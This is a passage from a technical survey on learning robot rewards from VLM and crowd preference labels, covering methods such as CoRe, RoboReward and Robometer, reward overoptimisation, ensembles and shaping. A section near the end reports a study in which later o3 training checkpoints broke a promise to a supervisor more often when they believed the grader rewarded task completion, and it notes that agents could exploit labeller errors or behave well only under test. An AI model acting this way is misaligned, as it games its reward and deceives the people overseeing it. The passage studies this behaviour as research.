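| Hunt a cow | 52% | 29% | 58% |

VLM-AR3L did better on all four, but none of the individual differences is reliable. Each figure is the average of the peak results from three training runs, and RL-VLM-F's standard errors are between 22 and 38 percentage points.

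Other tests support the design of the second network. Performance dropped notably when comparisons were not checked in both orders. Asking the VLM about progress at every step worked less well than using the trained network, despite taking about 20 times as many queries. The network learns from many noisy labels, so random mistakes partly cancel out.

### CoRe: adding a reward written as code

Both of VLM-AR3L's rewards come from images. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, added a reward that a language model writes as code:

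1. GPT-4.1 mini writes four candidate reward programs from a description of the task and the recorded data.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash compares pairs of videos of the robot, with images of the start and the goal for reference.
3. CoRe keeps the program that agrees with the most preference labels. It repeats this search five times during training.
4. A neural network learns a second reward, called the residual reward, from the same labels.
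5. The robot trains on the sum of the two rewards, each limited to between −0.5 and 0.5.

Eureka, the method that PrefEVO adapted, instead trains a robot with each program and keeps the program whose robot completes the task most often. On a hammering task, this can favour a program that mainly rewards the nail's position, so the robot learns to hit the nail with the hammer's handle. A judge comparing videos can count the use of the handle against the robot. Checking a program against stored labels also takes no extra training.

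The labels are good enough for this kind of selection if their errors are spread evenly. Averaged over ten tasks, Gemini's video labels were 51.5% correct, 15.0% wrong and 33.5% undecided. A perfect program would agree with about 77% of the decided labels, and one that is right on 80% of pairs would agree with about 66%. With a few hundred labels, that difference is easy to detect. But if Gemini always made the same mistake, the search would favour programs that shared it.

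Comparing single images gave worse labels, with 41.6% correct, 15.6% wrong and 42.8% undecided. Ni and colleagues counted a label as correct if it favoured the attempt closer to completing the task. By that standard, a label that rejected a successful blow with the handle would be wrong.

Gemini also estimates how complete the task is in each video frame, and the residual network learns to spread its reward over the frames in similar proportions. These estimates were only moderately accurate (their rank correlation with true progress was 0.48), but using them raised the learned reward's correlation with progress from 0.56 to 0.77. Adding the code reward raised it to 0.88.

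| Reward | Press a button | Hammer a nail | Insert a peg | Average of seven arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 59% | 54% | 88% | 83% |
| Residual only | 9% | 49% | 36% | 59% |
| CoRe, both | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Eureka | 67% | 33% | 67% | 76% |
| RL-VLM-F | 0% | 73% | 15% | 57% |

On the other three simulated tasks, with cloth, rope and water, the residual reward did better than the code reward, and the combination again did best. The shape of a cloth is hard to describe in code, and the network struggled to learn long tasks from so few labels. CoRe used 500 labels for each arm task and 150 to 200 for the others, at an average cost of $0.37 per training run.

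RL-VLM-F may have been at a disadvantage in these tests because it had 5,000 labels per arm task, compared with up to 20,000 in its original tests. The 98% result on the hammering task also doesn't prove that the robot used the hammer properly, because a blow with the handle can pass the success check.

Ni and colleagues then transferred the trained policies to a real robot arm and ran 20 trials per task. CoRe opened a drawer in 90% of trials (80% for the best other method), turned a dial in 70% (45%) and hammered a nail in 80% (35%). Only the hammering gap is clearly too large to be chance. CoRe also folded a cloth and straightened a rope more accurately than the others. Gemini had judged only simulated videos, so the trials don't test its labels on real camera footage.

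### RoboReward: a judge trained on robot attempts

General VLMs are trained on few examples of robots failing. *RoboReward* trains VLMs to score the progress in a video of a whole attempt, from 1 for no relevant change to 5 for complete success. Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the developers turned successes into failures by cutting videos short or pairing full videos with instructions that the robot hadn't carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is only a partial success if the instruction was to put it on a shelf. Together with attempts that people had scored, this gave 45,072 training examples.

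GPT-5 mini planned the false instructions and checked the resulting scores, so RoboReward partly learns GPT-5 mini's judgments. People then checked the 2,831 test examples, but they saw GPT-5 mini's explanation beside each score, which may have made them more likely to accept its mistakes. The table gives the average distance between a model's score and the correct one.

| Model | All test examples | Attempts originally scored by people |
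|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the starting point for RoboReward 8B | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

RoboReward 8B ranked first of 22 models. Training reduced the error by 0.23 overall, but by only 0.08 on the attempts that people had scored. Part of the larger gain may come from the model learning how the developers' method constructs and scores its examples.

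The developers also used RoboReward to improve a real robot arm that had already learned from demonstrations. They compared this with having a person give the arm a reward of 1 for each success and 0 otherwise.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

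Each figure comes from 20 trials. If human rewards and RoboReward worked equally well, a gap as large as the one on the monkey task would occur about 20% of the time. RoboReward's lead over Gemini on that task is harder to attribute to chance. Gemini, which Google trained for robotics, gave a closed drawer 5 out of 5 and an open one 2 out of 5. When asked to describe the closed-drawer video, it wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled.

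### TrustRoboReward: changing scores to fit comparisons

RoboReward learns only from scores. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, also asked GPT-5 mini to compare the same videos, and they added scores and comparisons of answers to questions about the videos. In 20.15% of the pairs with both kinds of label, the attempt with the lower score won the comparison, so a model trained on both kinds would get contradictory labels.

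Their solution keeps the comparisons and changes the scores as little as possible, using a standard technique called isotonic regression. A program lists the attempts from worst to best according to the comparisons. Whenever a score is lower than the one before it, the program replaces both with their average, and keeps merging until the scores never fall. It then rounds them to whole numbers. Suppose a judge scores four attempts at opening a door:

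| Attempt, from worst to best by comparison | Original score | After the first merge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand rests on the handle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hand turns the handle | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Door opens halfway | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Door opens fully | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The 4 and 3 are in the wrong order, so the program replaces both with their average, 3.5. The next score, 2, is lower than 3.5, so the program replaces all three original scores with their average, 3. If the true scores are 1, 2, 3 and 5, the sum of squared errors falls from 13 to 5. Wang, Zhan and colleagues proved that, before rounding, this correction never increases that sum if the comparisons are right.

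The corrected scores no longer contradict the comparisons, but they don't distinguish turning the handle from opening the door. Wrong comparisons can do more damage. Suppose the original scores were correct, but the judge missed the open door and ranked that attempt last. The program would average 5, 1 and 2 to get 2.67, leave the 3 unchanged, and round all four scores to 3.

Some evidence supports trusting the comparisons more. On 1,000 test examples, the trained model's comparisons correlated with human judgements at 0.55, and its scores at 0.42. The real groups also contained at most three attempts. Fewer than 1% of groups had comparisons that went in a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and experts corrected them.

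| Model | Overall accuracy | Agreement between scores and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 78.1 | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, trained on the original labels | 77.1 | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, trained on the corrected labels | 78.0 | 71.9% |

Correcting the scores made the model more consistent but hardly more accurate. The small gain in accuracy may have come from a second stage of training that was added with the correction. Without that stage, the corrected version's accuracy was 76.6, below that of the model trained on the original labels.

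Wang, Zhan and colleagues also used the model to guide an AI system that generates videos of robots doing tasks. In a test without physical robots, three annotators preferred these videos to ones guided by RoboReward 4B in about 69% of 68 comparisons.

### Robometer: comparisons without a labeller

*Robometer* also combines scores and comparisons, but derives most of its labels from what is already known about each video. Its training data contains over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. For a successful attempt, the progress label rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Many failures have no such label, because nobody has recorded how far the robot got at each moment. They can still be used in comparisons, which the developers construct in three ways:

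- A successful attempt beats a failed one at the same task.
- An attempt at the instructed task beats an attempt at a different task.
- A video played forwards beats a copy that runs partly or entirely backwards.

No person or VLM has to compare two videos. The data can still contain some VLM mistakes, because in one source a VLM decided which attempts had succeeded.

The developers tested the model on attempts of varying quality, in scenes outside the training data. The test videos showed six kinds of body, including human hands, and three of the six were also absent from the training data. Performance was measured with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Training on progress labels alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The model's ability to track progress through successful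 videos barely changed. The comparisons mainly helped it recognise poor attempts, which it can't learn to do from progress labels on successful ones.

On the same test, RoboReward 4B scored 0.50, and GPT-5 mini, which rated progress from shuffled video frames, scored 0.19. When the developers trained Robometer on RoboReward's examples, it scored 0.55, so Robometer's larger dataset accounts for more of its lead than its training method does.

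Robometer also beat RoboReward 4B at training a real arm, again with 20 trials per result. On a one-stage task, the arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and didn't improve with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object. A top score ended the attempt, so the arm couldn't correct the mistake.

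### Does a trained judge replace a panel?

Robometer's test allows a rough estimate of whether combining models would help. If ties are broken at random, the τ values imply that Robometer orders 82% of pairs correctly, RoboReward 4B 75% and GPT-5 mini about 60%. Even if their errors were independent, a majority vote of the three would be right on 82% of pairs, no better than Robometer alone. Weighting each vote by the model's log-odds of being correct wouldn't help either, because Robometer's weight would be 1.52 and the other two would have a combined weight of 1.50, so they could never outvote it.

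A second judge would help only if it were nearly as good as Robometer and made different mistakes. RoboReward's mistakes are unlikely to be very independent of Robometer's, because both models are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL and Robometer's training data includes RoboReward's 45,072 examples. The general models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model might be a more useful second judge.

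One trained judge can therefore replace a panel of weaker general models, but it still needs to be tested on the specific robot and task. RoboReward 8B's average error on a two-armed robot was 1.39, about twice its overall average. Robometer uses only a few frames of each video and can't detect contact forces or an unstable grip until they have a visible effect. A program that reads force sensors could catch some of those failures, so it may be a better addition than another model that uses the same video.

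## From wrong labels to wrong behaviour

An agent repeats whatever earns the most reward, so a reward model's mistakes do more harm in training than their frequency suggests. RoboReward, for example, has given top scores for picking up the wrong object. Wrong labels can cause such mistakes, but a reward model can also make them when every label is right.

### How training finds a rare mistake

Suppose a VLM compares the final images of a robot's attempts to open a door. It judges most images correctly, but when the gripper jams against the frame, it mistakes the dark gripper for an open doorway. It prefers images of the jammed gripper even to those of doors that are really open, so the reward model learns to give jamming the highest reward.

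| How the attempt ends | Share of recorded attempts | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand away from the handle | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Hand on the handle | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| Door half open | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| Door open | 4% | 4 | 4 |
| Gripper jammed against the frame | 1% | 0 | 5 |

Random test pairs rarely include a jam. Among those with different endings, the learned reward ranks 96.5% correctly, so a test on 20 of them has a 49% chance of finding no mistakes.

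Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to optimise against a learned reward. A program draws several attempts at random and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

| Attempts to choose from | Average learned reward of the choice | Average true reward of the choice | Chance of choosing a jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1% |
| 10 | 3.29 | 2.82 | 10% |
| 100 | 4.63 | 1.46 | 63% |
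| 1,000 | 5.00 | 0.00 | Nearly 100% |

A little selection raises the true reward, because open doors are more common than jams. With more selection, the true reward falls sharply while the learned reward keeps rising, so the fall can't be detected from the learned reward alone.

Once the arm has jammed a few times by chance, reinforcement learning can train it to repeat the movement until most attempts end in a jam. In a loop like PEBBLE's, clips of these attempts go back to the labeller, which would correct the reward if the labeller recognised a jam. This VLM doesn't, so its new labels repeat the mistake.

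The harm depends on which behaviour the error favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every reward is harmless because the ranking stays the same. If all five learned rewards were 5 points too high, the program would still choose open doors, but raising only one of them by 5 points is enough to make it choose the wrong behaviour.

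### Correct labels can teach the wrong reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on much better data than most robots have. A program labelled 52,326 pairs of simulated attempts by their true reward, and the models' inputs included every measurement needed to calculate that reward. The models ranked new pairs almost perfectly, but robots trained on the learned rewards often failed.

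| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots were good at maximising their learned rewards. On the reaching task, the failing arm folded itself up and spun, which earned it a learned reward of 45.0. An arm trained on the true reward scored only 3.4 on the same learned reward. In the training data, faster joints went with slightly better attempts, so the reward model gave a small reward for speed. No recorded attempt spun very fast, so nothing in the labels limited that reward.

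The spoon example shows how two rewards can fit the same labels. Let $y$ be the spoon's distance from the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind the head. In most recorded attempts, the spoon approached from the front, where a smaller $y$ is better. Rewards of $-|y|$ and $-y$ both rank 0 cm above 10 cm and 10 cm above 30 cm. But at −10 cm, the first gives −10 and the second gives +10. The reward model had learned something like the second, so the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

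Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, where the reward model gives reward for something that merely accompanies success. More labellers can't fix it, because they would all give the same correct labels. Removing irrelevant measurements such as joint speed greatly improved the reaching arm's performance, but it didn't help the feeding robot, which needs the spoon's position to do the task.

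Wrong labels made the confusion worse. When Tien and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, accuracy on test pairs stayed high but the robots' performance fell sharply. Skipping pairs in which both attempts were poor also did serious harm, although PEBBLE had learned well from a teacher that skipped such pairs. PEBBLE probably did better because it keeps collecting labels as behaviour changes, while Tien and colleagues learned each reward once from a fixed dataset. New labels on the spinning arm might have corrected its reward.

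Missing information was even more damaging. When the reward model received no data about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded in 4.0% of attempts instead of 97.3%. A robot that lacked the same data but was given the true reward succeeded in 99.0%. The robot could do the task without tracking the food, so it failed because the reward model couldn't learn the task from the data it had.

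### Adding a reason to each label

A preference label records which attempt was preferred, but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A reward model can fit all these labels using colour alone, and then score a small red box above a large blue one.

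Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to the label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, $u$, and the task description into another, $g$. A trainable network summarises each attempt as a third list, $z$, and the reward is the product $z\cdot g$. ReCouPLe splits $z$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$z_{\text{reason}} = \frac{z\cdot u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u, \qquad z_{\text{rest}} = z - z_{\text{reason}}.$$

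Suppose $u=(1,0)$, $g=(0.8,0.6)$, and the network has stored size in the first number and colour in the second.

| Box | $z$ | Reward from the reason | Reward from the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | (3, 2) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Small blue | (1, −1) | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Large blue | (3, −1) | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Small red | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The totals are right for the first two boxes, the only ones in the training data, but wrong for the last two. ReCouPLe trains the reason's part of the reward to predict the label. The stricter of its two versions also penalises any difference between the rewards the two attempts get from the remaining part. If that difference falls to zero, the large box scores 1.6 higher whatever its colour.

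Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The table shows how often image-trained reward models ranked attempts correctly after the colours were swapped.

| Training | Pick up | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, one task at a time | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| Labels only, four tasks together | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
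| Reasons as an extra prediction target | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

The gains were smaller when the reward models received measured positions instead of images, and on the pulling task ReCouPLe did slightly worse than training on labels alone. Even with 75% of the reasons missing, ReCouPLe ranked 78.3% of the colour-swapped picking pairs correctly in a two-task test with measured positions, compared with 54.0% for labels alone.

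Part of the success comes from the choice of tasks. During training, the larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up or pull it, and blue when the robot had to place or push it, so neither colour matched "larger" in all four tasks. With only one task, the network could store colour in the direction for "larger", and the split wouldn't detect it.

The reasons were also correct, because a program generated them. VLMs often write reasons when they compare images, so reasons would be easy to collect. But GPT-4o-mini gave a false reason for preferring one button-press attempt over another, and ReCouPLe would train the reward to match a false reason too.

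### Too much optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, which were therefore correct by definition, then optimised a language model's answers against each smaller model and scored the answers with the large one.

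The true score rose at first and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The true gain closely followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \ \text{for best-of-n selection}, \qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)\ \text{for reinforcement learning},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, best-of-n selection does best at $d = 2$, which means choosing from about 150 answers. At $d = 4$, the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

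Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect on the true score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Independent noise alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Each extra point of learned reward then brings, on average, $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ points of true reward, or half a point if the variances are equal. This fraction is positive, so the true reward would keep rising. A fall requires another kind of error, such as the high learned reward for jamming the gripper.

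Skipping the reward model, as PLARE does, doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' second formula also fits language models trained directly on preference labels, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same problem in reinforcement learning, direct training on labels and best-of-n selection. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, true quality can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, rather than rise and then fall.

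*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. It proves, for a simplified model, that the best possible gain grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, further optimisation can't bring much more true reward and may reduce it. In experiments with language models, the peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, although $\ln M$ fitted almost as well. Either way, extra data brings sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

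The rule assumes that labels are correct or follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities. If a labeller consistently mistakes jams for open doors, the safe amount of optimisation may be much smaller.

### Merging labels and averaging reward models

Merging several labellers' answers changes the data before the reward model learns from it. Another approach, which corrects different errors, is to train several reward models, usually on the same labels, and give the agent their average score.

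| Source of the error | Merging labels | Averaging reward models |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller misreads a pair | Often corrects it | Little effect, because every model trains on the wrong label |
| One reward model guesses badly about unfamiliar behaviour | No effect | Reduces it |
| Most labellers misread the same kind of pair | No effect | No effect |
| Correct labels fit a misleading feature such as colour | No effect | Helps only if the models rely on different features |

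In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested averaging with 25 reward models per task. They trained five language models from scratch with different random starting points, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But on two of the tasks, reward models built on different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

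Averaging five reward models gave better results than using one, especially when the five were built from different language models. Some failures remained because all the reward models made similar mistakes. Systems trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and systems trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Chatbots trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers.

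Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why such failures are hard to detect. Suppose each judge's error is a shared part $c$ plus an individual part $u$, and the parts are independent. With $J$ judges,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

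If $\mathrm{Var}(c)=1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u)=4$, the average error of five judges has variance 1.8, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 1. The judges' expected disagreement is 3.2, whatever the size of the shared error. PEBBLE requests labels where its reward networks disagree most, so a mistake they all share does not make a request more likely.

Optimisation magnifies the error that the judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a program chooses the answer with the highest average score from $K$ answers, that score overstates the answer's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, leaving out any constant error that affects all the answers equally. Here $v$ measures the spread of the average score's error, and equals its variance if the errors are normally distributed. For the five judges above, the limit is 4.1 points with 100 answers and 5.8 with 10,000. For an unlimited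 panel, it is still 3.0 and 4.3.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. An average of unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result as more models are added, but shared mistakes limit how much true reward the average can recover. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same effect when training a language model to solve maths problems with rewards from a panel of models. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the panel's reward kept rising, just as with a single evaluator.

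Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the panel. One outside judge isn't enough to measure the error precisely, because random noise in that judge's scores can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact test and a separate judge. In the door example, these could be a sensor on the hinge and a person watching from another angle.

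### When the agent aims at the grader

An arm can discover by trial and error that jamming is rewarded. A language model may also have beliefs about how its work is graded, and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes this more likely, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

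They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

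| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Harmless choices of coding style showed the same trend, averaged over 14 coding tests. When the documents described a conflict between the grader and users or leadership, later versions sided more with the grader. Little changed during training when the conflict was between users and leadership.

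The trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others, and these versions aren't the o3 that OpenAI released. A small network that turns joint angles into movements can't hold such beliefs, so the result applies to agents built on language models. Those agents could predict a labeller's consistent mistake and deliberately exploit it. They could also behave well in a test only because they expect the test to reward it.

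### Shaping: a safeguard against wrong labels

Potential-based shaping, introduced earlier, limits the damage because wrong labels can distort only the extra reward, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, and not the reward for success. Over an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots+\big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

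Every score between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state always has a score of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't change its starting state, so all policies gain or lose the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

Suppose the labels wrongly give a jammed gripper a score of 0.9. With $\gamma = 1$ and a reward of 1 for opening the door, two attempts compare as follows.

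| Attempt | Scores along the way | Extra rewards | Reward for success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the handle and open the door | 0.2, 0.5, 0 | +0.3, −0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Jam the gripper until time runs out | 0.2, 0.9, 0 | +0.7, −0.9 | 0 | −0.2 |

The jam earns 0.7 at first but loses 0.9 when the attempt ends. Its final score has to be zero because, if it stayed at 0.9, the arm would keep the 0.7, and different endings would earn different bonuses.

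*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* applies this idea to labels from small VLMs that run on a single graphics card. Its method, VLM-PBRS, keeps every score below 0.9, so reaching the goal, which earns 1, is always worthwhile. Across seven simulated robot tasks, 47.7% to 75.3% of the VLMs' decided labels were correct.

On the five tasks with better-than-chance labels, VLM-PBRS learned faster than an agent trained only on the reward for success. Simply adding RL-VLM-F's learned reward to the reward for success worked about as well on two of these tasks, but interfered with learning on the other three. On the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance, VLM-PBRS helped slightly.

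In another test, a program replaced the VLM and gave labels of a fixed accuracy while an arm learned to open a door. Labels that were at least 60% accurate sped up learning. With labels less than 50% accurate, the arm tended to learn more slowly at first than it did without shaping, but it still learned to open the door, even when every label was wrong. It eventually did better than without shaping, perhaps because the wrong scores led it to explore more.

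The agent may still fail to find the best policy, even though the guarantee says that shaping leaves that policy unchanged. Many agents trained only on the reward for success never reached the goal, and misleading scores could also keep an agent away from it. The method needs a reliable way to detect success. A simulator can read the door's angle, but if a VLM decides whether the door is open, its mistakes can directly reward a jam. Shaping also preserves any gaps in the original reward. If an open door earns 1 even when the arm has damaged the frame, careless opening remains as good as careful opening under that reward.

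### When disagreement isn't error

A hinge sensor can show whether a door is open, but how fast a robot should bring a spoon to someone's mouth depends on what people want. Most methods for merging labels, including Dawid and Skene's, assume that each pair has one right answer and treat disagreement as error. If people want different things, merging their labels decides whose wishes count.

Suppose 60% of people like a quick approach best, then a moderate one, then a slow one. The other 40% like the moderate approach best, then the slow one, then the quick one. A reward model trains on all their labels, with each pair of approaches compared equally often.

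| Approach | Share preferring it to quick | Share preferring it to moderate | Share preferring it to slow | Average share | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Moderate | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Slow | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The moderate approach gets the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer the quick one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each approach one number, and no three numbers can reproduce all these shares. Training therefore settles where each approach's predicted wins match its actual wins in total:

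$$\sum_{j\neq i} q_{ij} = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the share of people who prefer $i$ to $j$, and $r_i$ is the learned reward. The right-hand side grows with $r_i$, so the approach with the most wins gets the highest reward. This is the Borda count, a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet. Nobody chose it as the way to settle the disagreement.

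The quick approach would win instead if the designer merged the votes on each pair by majority before training, or left the slow clips out of the comparisons. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on how the designer merges the labels and which clips people see, even if nobody changes their mind.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that no way of combining different preferences is neutral. She writes about chatbots, but the argument also applies to a robot that serves one person. Training on averaged preferences suits an "average user" who may not exist. If people split 60 to 40 on each of three unrelated choices, such as speed, angle and distance, only about 22% are in the majority on all three.

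Estimating reliability can make this worse. A person who consistently prefers a slower spoon looks like an inaccurate labeller, and Crowd-PrefRL could even reverse that person's votes. Asking the same person again helps to identify random mistakes, because a real preference should stay the same. A consistent misreading would also stay the same, so it helps to show the clip from another angle. If the person then changes their answer, the original camera angle probably caused the misreading.

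A panel of VLMs can't learn what one user wants unless the user provides some information. PrefCLM's feeding study got this information by asking each participant to describe how the arm should move. Learning everything from one person would require many labels, but much of the task is the same for everyone. Gârbacea describes one approach that splits the reward into a shared part and a personal part. For a feeding robot, everyone's labels could teach it not to spill the food, while the user's own labels set the speed. She would also keep safety limits that apply to everyone, so a user who prefers a faster spoon could raise the speed only up to the safe limit.
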